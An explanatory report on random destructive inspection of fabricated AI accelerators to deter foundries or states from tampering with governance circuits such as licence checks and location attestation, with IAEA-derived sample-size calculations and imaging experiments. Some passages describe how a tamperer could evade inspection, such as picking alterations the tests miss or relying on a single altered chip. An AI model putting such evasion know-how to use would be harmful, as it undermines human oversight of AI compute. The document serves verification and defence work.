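# Random sampling inspection as a deterrent against tampering in fabricated AI chips

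## What the inspections are meant to protect, and from whom

Random sampling inspection is a proposed way to deter a chip factory from secretly altering the AI chips it makes. An inspector would pick a small random share of the finished chips, take them apart and compare their insides with the agreed design. The inspected chips would never be used again, and the rest would go to their buyers. Anyone thinking of altering some of the chips would run the risk that the inspector picks an altered one.

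The chips are accelerators, built for training or running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Accelerators are attractive for enforcing rules about AI because, as Petrie and Aarne point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), advanced AI development needs many of them and few companies make them. An accelerator might, for example, stop working without a current licence or prove where it is. Such rules depend on the circuits that enforce them, and the company that fabricates the chips, or a government that controls the company, has the best opportunity to weaken those circuits.

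### From design to data centre

The company whose name is on an accelerator usually does not make it. Nvidia designs its chips and sends the layout files to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates Nvidia's leading accelerators. The layout becomes a mask set, the patterned plates the foundry uses to print every wafer of that design. A wafer is a disc of silicon, 30 centimetres across in modern plants. The foundry builds circuits on it layer by layer, printing a pattern from one mask and etching or depositing material, then repeating the process with dozens of other masks. The result is a grid of identical rectangles, each called a die once it is cut out.

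Foundries process wafers in lots, commonly of 25. A wafer has room for roughly sixty dies of the largest accelerator size, so a lot starts with about 1,500 dies, of which perhaps 1,000 work. For the calculations, we assume a shipment of N = 1,000,000 accelerators from 1,000 such lots.

A packaging plant, which may belong to the foundry or to another firm, then mounts the dies next to stacks of memory on a base that carries power and signals. Other firms put the packages on boards and the boards in servers, and a cloud company or an AI developer buys the servers. At some point in this process, someone also writes secret keys and permanent settings into each chip, which gives it a unique identity.

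The number of chips affected depends largely on where in this chain the interference happens. An altered mask set changes every chip printed from it, potentially the full million. A change to how one lot is processed affects about a thousand chips. Interference at the step where chips receive their keys could affect any number of them, even just one.

### The circuits that carry the rules

Governance circuitry means the parts of a chip that enforce rules on its use or attest that the user has followed them. The most basic example is secure boot, which allows a chip to run only firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Many devices add rollback protection, which blocks a return to older firmware with known vulnerabilities. Engineers call the part that checks the signature a root of trust, since any rule written into firmware depends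 on it.

A licence check could be added to that. Petrie and Aarne describe modified firmware that would keep the accelerator running only if the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorised it. The regulator could make each renewal conditional on evidence that the owner had used the chip as promised. The licence could then secure commitments about future behaviour, as well as switch the chip on or off.

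Location attestation relies on a secret key stored in the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The proof depends on the key existing only in that chip.

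Petrie and Aarne want a more ambitious system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" would monitor what the accelerator does and check it against rules that the parties to an agreement can update. A secure enclosure around it would show signs of physical interference or, in the stricter version, permanently disable the accelerator when someone breaks in. They see security advantages in building the guarantee processor into the main chip: signals that stay on the chip are harder to modify, and nobody can divert chips before the processor is added, because both come from the same mask. But this protection against people who handle the chip later requires more trust in whoever fabricates it.

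### Why the factory's own tests do not settle it

Every foundry already tests its chips. Machines touch probes to each die on the wafer, feed in prepared patterns of signals and compare the results with the output expected from the design. Further tests follow after packaging. This catches broken wires, dead transistors and chips that run too slowly. But engineers derive the test patterns from the design, so a pass means that the functions in the design work, not that the chip contains nothing else or that a protective function would work under untested conditions. Nobody could test every condition, because a circuit that stores only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible states and a tester has seconds or minutes for each chip.

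Independent testing would solve part of the problem. In their companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) want someone other than the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor. They would assign chips to testing facilities at random so that a foundry couldn't steer altered chips to a friendly laboratory. However, an honest laboratory running the same test patterns would still miss any alterations those patterns can't detect.

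To find that, an inspector has to look at the circuits themselves. An accelerator's transistors lie under a dozen or more layers of metal wiring, and each layer hides the one beneath. The inspector removes one layer, photographs the exposed surface with an electron microscope, compares the image with the layout, and goes on to the next. This process destroys the chip, and even then some alterations barely show in an image. Inspecting the whole shipment this way would leave the buyers with nothing to install, so inspectors can check only a sample this thoroughly.

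### Who might tamper, and for what

Tampering here means deliberately departing from the agreed design during production in a way that weakens the governance circuitry. A foundry could do this on its own initiative, but it is hard to see why it would want to. It controls the mask sets, the wafer processing and often the packaging, so it could alter a single lot or its whole output. But it has little use for accelerators with weakened governance circuitry unless somebody is paying for them, and its business depends on customers who trust it with their most valuable designs and expect the chips to match.

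A state that compels its foundry to tamper with chips is the more serious suspect. It may want to run AI projects that an agreement forbids. It can order managers to keep quiet, it may also control the packaging plant and the testing laboratory, and it can choose to accept the foundry's loss of business.

An insider, by contrast, works for an outside party without management's knowledge. Insiders can tamper only with the steps their jobs give them access to, and the foundry has its own reasons to catch them. Many of the precautions in Aarne and Petrie's plan mainly address this threat: access controls, security cameras, background checks for links to intelligence agencies, and on-site observers from each major bloc. Background checks would do little against a state whose own agencies carry them out, though the observers might do more.

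A tamperer may want to escape the rules on chips it will use itself, in which case the number it needs depends on what it plans to do. Aarne and Petrie think that getting around limits on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, that forbidden fine-tuning or deployment could start with a few, and that extracting a powerful model from a protected system might take only one. The tamperer also has to get hold of the altered chips. To make that harder, Aarne and Petrie would give every customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody could predictably buy a compromised batch.

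The tamperer may instead want to plant a weakness in a rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a bloc that builds a flaw into the operating-licence mechanism of the other side's accelerators and can later restrict them in ways the owners did not expect. A victim of sabotage has the chips in its own data centres and good reason to take a few apart, even years after delivery. But a state that has weakened its own chips will not volunteer them, so an outside inspector needs to draw the sample before that state takes delivery.

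If two blocs completely distrust each other's factories, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and having the device lock down if their outputs disagree. By their illustrative figures, this might raise the overhead of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost. The part that compares the outputs would also need a protective enclosure that both blocs trust.

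Comparing a chip with its design cannot expose a weakness in the design itself, because a chip that faithfully reproduces a flawed design will pass. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. To guard against such flaws, they propose a joint design process in which the parties justify each choice to one another. Sampling inspection would begin only after the parties have agreed on a design.

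### Where the proposal came from

Random inspection was first proposed for chips already in use. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that accelerators in data centres keep a record of the models they are training, and that inspectors check the records on a random sample of chips against the developer's account. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) drew on the history of nuclear agreements to examine random inspection of working chips. Both papers were concerned with detecting forbidden uses of chips. But a chip's records are useful only if they are accurate, and tampering during fabrication could make them false.

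In 2025, Petrie and Aarne suggested scanning randomly selected chips and comparing them with an open design. The openness matters because an inspector without the layout has nothing to compare the images with. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's report the same year on mechanisms for verifying international agreements about AI development also raised the option of checking a small number of fabricated chips.

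Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the key member states or both sample about one finished device in a thousand. In the million-chip shipment, that is n = 1,000 inspected chips, a sampling rate of p = n/N = 0.001. Inspectors would first test each device extensively and "fuzz" it, feeding it masses of unexpected input to see whether it misbehaves. They would also try to set off the self-disablement mechanism to make sure it works. Then they would image the chip in detail and compare the images with the design. At this rate, by their calculation, a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63% chance of being caught.

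The plan allows inspectors to perform the more expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, on only a random subset of the sample. If they imaged one sampled chip in ten, the step most likely to reveal an altered circuit would cover 100 chips in a million.

Aarne and Petrie intended sampling to be used alongside other safeguards. Where feasible, they would also lock manufacturing equipment so that a machine could switch to another chip design only if the international body's representative authorised it. Devices would travel between plants in tamper-evident packaging, and outside security researchers could obtain randomly selected devices to attack.

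### Accelerators and the law in late 2026

Accelerators on sale today already have some of the groundwork. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had secure boot and a built-in key for proving their identity for several years, but not a licence check. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Nvidia denied building backdoors or remote off-switches into its products and opposed adding any, on the grounds that they would give hackers a way in.

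In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a software tool that uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Business Standard, *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*), and the company also checks at customers' sites that products have stayed where they are allowed to be.

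The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would give checks of this kind legal force. It is aimed at smuggling, chiefly of chips that companies sell abroad legally and middlemen then divert to China. The original Senate version would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). That text does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it lets the Commerce Department waive some requirements (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026).

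The March text of the Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment, and the term is broad. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by a US-headquartered company, timed location checks through a trusted server, and anything else the Commerce Secretary might accept. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, interprets the March text as requiring only one of these. Rehman also objects that the audits are "periodic" when they should be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who knows the date can move the evidence. This objection seems right, and applies equally to inspections at a foundry.

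Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December 2026. Its backers want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. One advocate puts the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a verified licence before it could connect.

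The mechanisms that the bill lists, like Nvidia's own checks, concern where a chip is and who holds it. None of them involves opening a chip to see whether the foundry followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose their one-in-a-thousand sample for an international body that states would first have to create, and they cite no scheme already running. A licensing law like Foster's would give somebody a much stronger reason to want altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie estimate that chips with guarantee hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on them.

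## How many chips must be inspected to catch tampering

Aarne and Petrie suggest inspecting one chip in a thousand. This would almost certainly reveal tampering if a foundry had altered a tenth of its output, but would almost certainly miss it if the foundry had altered only ten chips. Both results come from a short calculation that nuclear inspectors also use.

The calculation assumes that inspectors draw the sample at random, so every chip in the shipment is equally likely to be in it, and that inspecting a tampered chip always exposes the tampering. Nuclear inspectors distinguish the selection probability, which is the chance of picking an item that someone has interfered with, from the identification probability, which is the chance of recognising the interference. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* lists both among the concepts that inspectors need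 to understand thoroughly. Setting the identification probability to 100% is optimistic, so the sample sizes below are minimums.

### Drawing at least one tampered chip

Suppose a box holds ten chips, two of them tampered with, and an inspector picks three at random. There are 120 ways to pick the three, and in 56 of them all three chips are sound. The inspector therefore misses the tampering 47% of the time and catches it 53%.

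The same count works for any shipment. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to pick n chips from N. If m chips are tampered, N − m are sound, and C(N − m, n) of the possible samples contain only sound chips. The detection probability, which is the chance that the sample includes at least one tampered chip, is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

For a million chips these counts can run to thousands of digits, so it is easier to use an approximation. Imagine drawing the chips one at a time. The chance that the first is sound is 1 − f, where f = m/N is the tampered share. Removing that chip slightly changes the mix of those left, but if the sample is a small fraction of the shipment the change hardly matters. The chance that all n chips are sound is then about (1 − f)^n, which gives the "share formula":

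P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

It is also possible to follow the tampered chips instead. Each has a chance p = n/N of being picked and 1 − p of escaping. If tampered chips are a small fraction of the shipment, what happens to one barely affects the others, and all m escape with a probability of about (1 − p)^m. This gives the "rate formula":

P ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^m

Both approximations slightly understate the inspector's chances. For the box of ten they give 49% and 51%, when the true figure is 53%, and ten chips is about as hard a test as anyone would try. With a million chips the errors are usually negligible, but the share formula is badly wrong when very few chips have been tampered with. If only one chip in the million has been, the formula gives almost three million inspections for a 95% chance of detection, because it in effect assumes that the inspector puts each chip back before drawing the next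 and so may examine the same chip repeatedly. The rate formula gives the correct number, 950,000.

When the sample and the tampered chips are both small fractions of the shipment, the two formulas agree, and P depends only on mn/N, the average number of tampered chips a sample would contain. The chance of missing them all is about e^(−mn/N), so an average of one tampered chip per sample gives a 63% chance of detection, and an average of three gives 95%.

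### The rule from nuclear safeguards

Inspectors usually have to work backwards, from the detection probability they want to the sample they need. Let β be the chance of missing the tampering that they are prepared to accept, so that β = 0.05 means 95% detection. Setting the rate formula's chance of a miss, (1 − n/N)^m, equal to β and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/m))

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this rule to check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors following its statistical manual sort the material at a plant into strata, which are groups of similar items. For each stratum, they need the number of items, the amount of material in each item, and the goal quantity, which is the amount whose disappearance they want to be able to detect. Dividing the goal quantity by the amount per item gives m, the number of items someone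 would have to empty to remove that much.

One of the manual's examples is a uranium fuel plant with 12,000 items of feed material, each holding 20 kg. The goal quantity is 1,500 kg, so a thief would have to empty 75 items. With β = 0.05, the rule gives 470 inspections, about 4% of the stock. Another example has 360 items containing 0.375 kg of plutonium each, and a goal quantity of 8 kg. A thief would have to empty about 21 items, and the inspectors need to check 48, or 13%. They have to check a larger fraction of the plutonium items because a thief could reach the goal quantity by emptying fewer of them.

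Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, tested this rule for the agency against the exact formula. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact formula required the same number of samples or up to three fewer. They suggest that the exact formula may be worth using when samples are expensive. Accelerators are expensive, but inspecting two or three fewer out of thousands would barely reduce the total cost.

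The manual also covers a thief who steals from several strata. Inspectors set the sample size in each stratum as if the whole goal quantity might come from there, which keeps the chance of finding at least one emptied item at 95% however the thief divides the theft. Similarly, if a foundry makes three models of accelerator and inspectors sample all three at the same rate p, the chance of missing all m tampered chips is still (1 − p)^m, however the foundry divides them among the models or between this year's shipment and next year's.

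The agency's statisticians also modeled inspection as a game in which the thief and the inspector each choose the best strategy against the other. For the uranium feed, this gave 479 inspections, compared with 470 under the simpler rule. The small difference is reassuring for anyone applying the rule to a foundry, which would also plan around the inspectors.

### Sample sizes for a million chips

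The table applies the exact formula to the shipment of 1,000,000 accelerators. The last two columns show the chance of detecting tampering if inspectors examine 1,000 chips, as Aarne and Petrie's rate implies, or 100.

| Tampered chips | Share of shipment | Inspections needed for 95% detection | Detection with 1,000 inspections | Detection with 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
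| 10,000 | 1% | 299 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,990 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,512 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 258,865 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 950,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The safeguards rule gives almost the same sample sizes, never more than two higher. Down to 100 tampered chips, each tenfold cut in tampering requires about ten times as many inspections. Below that, the sample grows more slowly because it is already a large share of the shipment. Inspection destroys the chips, so inspectors would have to destroy about 3% of the shipment to detect tampering if 100 chips were tampered with, and more than a quarter if ten were. If only one were, they would have to destroy nearly the whole shipment to be 95% sure of catching it.

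A higher chance of detection requires more inspections. With 1,000 tampered chips, inspecting 693 chips gives a 50% chance of detection, inspecting 2,990 gives 95%, and inspecting about 4,590 gives 99%. Which level is high enough depends on what the tamperer stands to lose if caught.

The number of inspections needed depends little on the size of the shipment, as long as the tampered share stays the same. If 1% of the chips are tampered with, inspectors need to check 299 chips in a shipment of either one million or ten million, 294 in a shipment of 10,000, and 258 in a shipment of 1,000. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

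This helps inspectors if tampering affects a fixed share of output, as it would if a foundry altered one of the ten mask sets it was using. But if a tamperer needs a fixed number of chips, a larger shipment makes them harder to find. A thousand tampered chips are 0.1% of a million but only 0.01% of ten million, so the sample needed for a 95% chance of detection rises from 2,990 to about 29,900.

### The 63% figure

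Aarne and Petrie's batch of 1,000 compromised devices is the third row of the table. The rate formula gives 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.632, so their 63% is correct. But in a footnote they call 1 − (1 − p)^n, where their n is the number of compromised chips, the probability of "none being sampled". That formula gives the probability that at least one is sampled. The probability of none is (1 − p)^n, or 37%.

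If 1,000 chips are compromised, a random sample of one in every thousand chips will contain one of them on average. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains none, a 37% chance that it contains exactly one and a 26% chance that it contains two or more. The chance of detection is therefore about 63%, and raising it to 95% would require sampling about three chips in every thousand.

These figures assume that inspectors image every sampled device. Aarne and Petrie's plan would let them image only some, and at one in ten they would compare just 100 devices with the design. If the alteration shows up only in the images, the detection probability is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%, and the foundry's chance of escaping detection rises from roughly one in three to nine in ten. The cheaper tests might reveal some alterations, and for those the detection probability would still be 63%. But a foundry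 that knows which tests every sampled chip will undergo has an obvious reason to choose an alteration that passes them. It is therefore safer to use the number of chips imaged in the formula.

Inspectors are more likely to catch a foundry that tampers repeatedly. If a foundry slips 1,000 altered chips into each of three successive shipments and inspectors check one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching it on the first shipment and a 95% chance across all three. If they catch it only on a later shipment, the buyer may have been using the earlier chips for years. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's objective as deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection", and a 63% chance on the first shipment creates more of that risk than a 63% chance built up over several.

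### The fewest chips that would serve the purpose

Inspectors don't know how many chips a tamperer has altered, but they can estimate the fewest it would need to alter for the effort to be worthwhile and plan their sample around that number. A sample likely to detect tampering at that level is even more likely to detect it when more chips have been altered.

Nuclear inspectors do the same. The agency bases its goal quantities on the "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a state to make a nuclear explosive. Krieger and Burr explain that the agency judges a sampling plan by its chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defective items to supply that much material. Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022) also treat the chance of finding at least one defective item as the usual measure for planning inspections and judging them afterwards.

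The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the amount of material needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, while the number of chips needed for a forbidden AI project depends on the project. The row of the table that applies therefore depends on whether the violation needs many compromised chips, a few or only one, a distinction Aarne and Petrie draw. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that random inspection of finished chips might significantly constrain a scheme that requires changes to a broad array of hardware. If one modified chip is enough, the report does not consider it feasible to guard against the danger this way.

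#### Large-scale training

Inspectors have the best chance of catching tampering when the chips are used to secretly train a large model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates how many H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU at the time, various training runs would occupy for a year. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would need ten. A hypothetical trillion-parameter model, trained with the recipe Google DeepMind used for Chinchilla, would need about 4,000, and a ten-trillion-parameter model about 412,000.

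If each accelerator enforces the rules on itself, the tamperer has to alter every chip the project uses. Inspecting 1,000 chips from the million-chip shipment would then have a 98% chance of catching a foundry that supplies the trillion-parameter project, while inspecting 100 would have a 33% chance. Tampering for a project the size of GPT-3 would almost always go undetected, but by 2026 such a project would be far too small to count as large-scale training.

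These numbers depend on how long the tamperer is willing to wait. The trillion-parameter run takes about 1.5 million chip-days, which could be 16,000 chips for three months, 4,000 for a year or 1,000 for four years. If one chip in a thousand is inspected, stretching the run from one year to four would cut the detection probability from 98% to 63%. Shavit found that waiting gains the cheat almost nothing under his own proposal, because inspectors return to the data centres regularly and a longer run exposes each chip to more rounds of sampling. Inspectors at a foundry, by contrast, have only one chance to pick each chip. The tamperer's main problem with waiting is that a model four years late may no longer be worth having.

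The minimum useful number also falls as technology improves. Shavit points out that more powerful chips and more efficient training methods both reduce the number of chips needed to produce a model of a given ability, so the number of inspections has to rise. He expects training runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples because those runs keep growing. That growth doesn't help enforce an agreement that forbids a fixed level of capability, so inspectors would need to revise the minimum useful number regularly.

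The required sample size is harder to calculate when chips differ in computing power. The usual nuclear safeguards plan assumes that every item in a stratum holds the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where amounts vary and the thief empties as few items as possible. This makes both the number of emptied items and the sample size needed to find one uncertain. If a shipment contains several models of accelerator, inspectors should assume that the tamperer will alter the most powerful ones, and calculate the smallest number of those that would be useful to the tamperer.

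A tamperer could also alter each chip only slightly. In the nuclear manual's equivalent case, a thief takes a fifth of the material from each item instead of all of it. The thief must then interfere with 375 items in the uranium plant rather than 75, so inspectors need to check only 96 items instead of 470, though their instruments must be sensitive enough to detect the smaller loss. Similarly, a tamperer who needs 1,000 fully compromised chips would need 5,000 if each hid only a fifth of its computing, and the inspections required for 95% detection would fall from 2,990 to about 600. Inspectors might not recognise the subtler alteration, however.

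Some designs would place the controls on a group of accelerators instead of on each one. For licences that cover the largest models, Harack and colleagues favour licensing a "pod" of many chips in a shared enclosure. If one control chip governs 50 accelerators, the million accelerators have 20,000 control chips, and a project using 10,000 accelerators needs 200 altered ones. The tampered share is still 1%, so about 300 inspections are still enough for 95% detection. A fixed sampling rate of one in a thousand would cover only 20 control chips and catch the tampering 18% of the time.

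#### Smaller violations

Fine-tuning an existing model, or running one where the rules forbid it, can begin on a single server, which often holds eight accelerators. If eight chips in a million were tampered with, 1,000 inspections would have a 0.8% chance of finding at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would mean destroying about 312,000 chips. Larger violations are easier to catch. Serving a forbidden model to many users might take hundreds or thousands of chips, and 1,000 inspections would have a 39% chance of finding at least one of 500 tampered chips. Sampling would therefore limit how far such a project could grow, but would do little to stop it from starting.

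#### A single chip

If a tamperer needs to alter only one chip, the exact formula reduces to P = n/N, so the chance of detection equals the sampling rate. Inspecting one chip in 1,000 would let the tamperer succeed 999 times out of 1,000, and tripling the sample would reduce that only to 997.

Harack and colleagues give an example of how one tampered chip could do a lot of harm. A group of accelerators may share a protected zone in which data is unencrypted, because each chip trusts the others. An attacker who controlled one modified chip there might be able to read large amounts of sensitive data from all of them, and could extract a powerful model this way. The tampered chip still has to end up in the right data centre, which is difficult if buyers receive chips at random. Beyond that, the design has to provide the protection, for example by ensuring that no single chip can unlock the data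 on the others.

### Yearly shipments and the size of training clusters

A shipment of a million accelerators is smaller than a year's production. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate, reported by the trade publication HPCwire, that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Writing in 2025, they expected the number of AI chips in data centres worldwide to reach the millions or tens of millions.

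At the 2023 volume, inspecting one in every thousand GPUs would use up 3,760 GPUs a year. If 1,000 chips had been tampered with, this would still have a 63% chance of catching at least one, because the probability depends on the sampling rate (p) and the number of tampered chips (m), not on the total number of chips (N). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 11,200 inspections, compared with 2,990 for the million-chip shipment.

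Tampering takes far fewer inspections to catch if there are enough altered chips to fill a training cluster. Google trained PaLM, its 2022 large language model, on about 6,000 chips. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s, and xAI's Colossus cluster opened the same year with about 100,000. If a foundry had hidden enough altered chips for one of these clusters among 3.76 million, 95% detection would have required about 1,900 inspections for a PaLM-sized cluster, 700 for Meta's and 110 for Colossus. Aarne and Petrie's rate would provide 3,760 inspections, well above the number needed for any of the three. If only a tenth of the sampled chips were imaged, the remaining 376 inspections would be enough only for Colossus.

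*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) assumes a much larger stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, deliberately far more than existed, and a serious violation that requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Using the share formula, Baker found that inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Even the higher figure is about one chip in 4,300, a lower rate than Aarne and Petrie propose. But Baker's inspectors would examine chips in data centres and storage facilities, and his calculation allows for taking chips out of use for a day, not for destroying them. Shavit thought that one inspector might check at least 1,000 chips a year by reading their logs and looking for signs of physical interference. Taking an accelerator apart layer by layer is far slower, so a foundry inspectorate could not count on anything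 close to that pace.

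## What a clean inspection result can miss

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that inspectors always notice tampering when they take a chip apart. In practice, inspectors sometimes overlook an alteration, so they need a larger sample. They also sometimes report an alteration that isn't there, which puts an honest foundry under suspicion. Some alterations may not show up in the images at all, however many chips the inspectors examine.

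Software does most of the comparison. Engineers build a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation, and the layout records which cell belongs where. After inspectors align their images of a layer with the layout, the software checks whether each cell looks like the type recorded there, and an analyst examines any cells it flags.

### Misses that vary from chip to chip

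Dirt can make inspectors miss alterations. *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), a Ruhr University Bochum news release about an experiment on real chips, mentions that a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the chip with the finest features. But dust settles in different places on different chips, so inspectors who miss an alteration on one chip may see it on the next.

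The sensitivity, s, is the chance that inspecting one tampered chip reveals the tampering, given that the method can see that kind of change. If a share f of the chips is tampered, each inspection exposes the tampering with probability sf instead of f, and the detection probability becomes

P ≈ 1 − (1 − sf)^n

If 10,000 of the million chips have been tampered with and inspection always reveals tampering, inspectors need to sample 299 chips for a 95% chance of detection. If inspection reveals the tampering only half the time (s = 0.5), they need to sample 598. Halving the sensitivity has about the same effect as halving the number of tampered chips, and inspectors can make up for it by doubling the sample.

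If only 1,000 chips have been tampered with and inspection recognizes the tampering in just half of those it examines, the sample needed for a 95% chance of detection rises from 2,990 chips to about 6,000. Aarne and Petrie's sample of one chip in a thousand would catch the tampering 39% of the time, compared with 63% if inspection were perfect. They acknowledge that imaging might miss a backdoor, but they don't account for this in their 63% figure.

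Doubling the sample stops working when very few chips have been tampered with. If there is just one, P = sp, so even destructively inspecting the entire shipment would reveal the tampering only half the time. Inspectors would have to improve the sensitivity, which the Bochum researchers suggest doing by working in a clean room and using microscopes designed for photographing chips.

### Misses that repeat on every chip

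A cleaner laboratory does not help inspectors find an altered part that looks the same as the original. Inspectors who miss such a change on the first chip will miss it on every other chip too, because their method cannot detect it.

The visibility, v, is the chance that the method can see the chosen kind of change at all. If it can, the previous formula gives the chance of detection. If it can't, the chance is zero. Overall,

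P = v[1 − (1 − sf)^n]

As the sample grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so P approaches v but never exceeds it. Suppose v = 0.7, s = 0.5 and 1% of the chips are tampered. Inspecting 299 chips gives a 54% chance of detection, 598 gives 66.5% and 1,000 gives 69.5%.

With 855 inspections, the chance of detection is 69%. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.5 and using the result, 0.35, as the sensitivity wrongly gives 95%, because it treats every inspection as a new chance to detect the change, even if the method cannot detect it at all.

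Inspectors cannot reach a 95% chance of detection unless v is above 0.95, and if v is only slightly above it, they must examine many more chips. At v = 0.96 and s = 0.5, they would need to examine 911 chips instead of 598.

Visibility also affects how much reassurance a clean result should give. Suppose the inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance that the foundry has altered 1% of its chips, and they examine 598 chips and find nothing. If they are certain the method can detect the alteration, their estimate falls to 0.6%. If they think there is only a 70% chance that it can (v = 0.7), their estimate falls to 3.6%, and an unlimited number of clean inspections could not bring it below 3.2%.

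The chance v that inspecting an altered chip reveals the alteration depends on which alteration the tamperer chooses. If a method detects 70% of the useful alterations and the tamperer chooses one at random, v is 0.7. A foundry that knows the method's weaknesses would choose from the other 30%, which would bring v close to zero. Sending chips to a second laboratory with the same equipment and software would not raise v, but adding a different method might. If the second method detected half of what the first one misses, and the tamperer were still choosing at random, v would rise from 0.7 to 0.85.

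### Tests on real chips

The Bochum experiment, published in 2023 by Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues, is one of the few public tests of whether imaging can find small alterations in modern chips. It used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate. They were made with four generations of manufacturing process, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer processes and finer features.

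The researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts instead. His colleagues then compared the chips with the edited layouts, without knowing what had changed or where. The software's task is the same as when it compares an altered chip with an unaltered layout. According to Ruhr University Bochum, the team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, and it wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells.

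Poor image quality might have caused the misses, in which case better equipment would raise the sensitivity. Or the original and substituted cells might have looked too similar. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images to find out.

Puschner's team had used the first example of each cell type as the reference for all the others. Dorschel and colleagues combined 50 examples of each type, which removes most of the random noise. They then compared the positions of the vias (the vertical connections between layers), which appear as bright dots. Their software flags a cell if another type fits it clearly better than the type in the layout.

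The table compares the two methods on the 24 changes that swapped one standard cell for another, six on each chip.

| Process | Caught / missed, 2023 | False flags, 2023 | Caught / missed, 2026 | False flags, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 / 0 | 136 | 6 / 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 / 0 | 6 | 6 / 0 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 / 0 | 11 | 6 / 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 / 3 | 343 | 6 / 0 | 91 |

The new method caught all 24, including the three that the first had missed. The images therefore already contained enough information to catch them all, and only the analysis had to improve. However, Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions were indistinguishable in these images.

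The effect on false flags was mixed. Dorschel and colleagues write that the number fell on three of the four chips, but their table shows a decrease on only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, it rose from 6 to over 5,000 because the software misclassified bright blemishes as vias. The researchers recommend using the two methods together because each works well on images that the other handles poorly.

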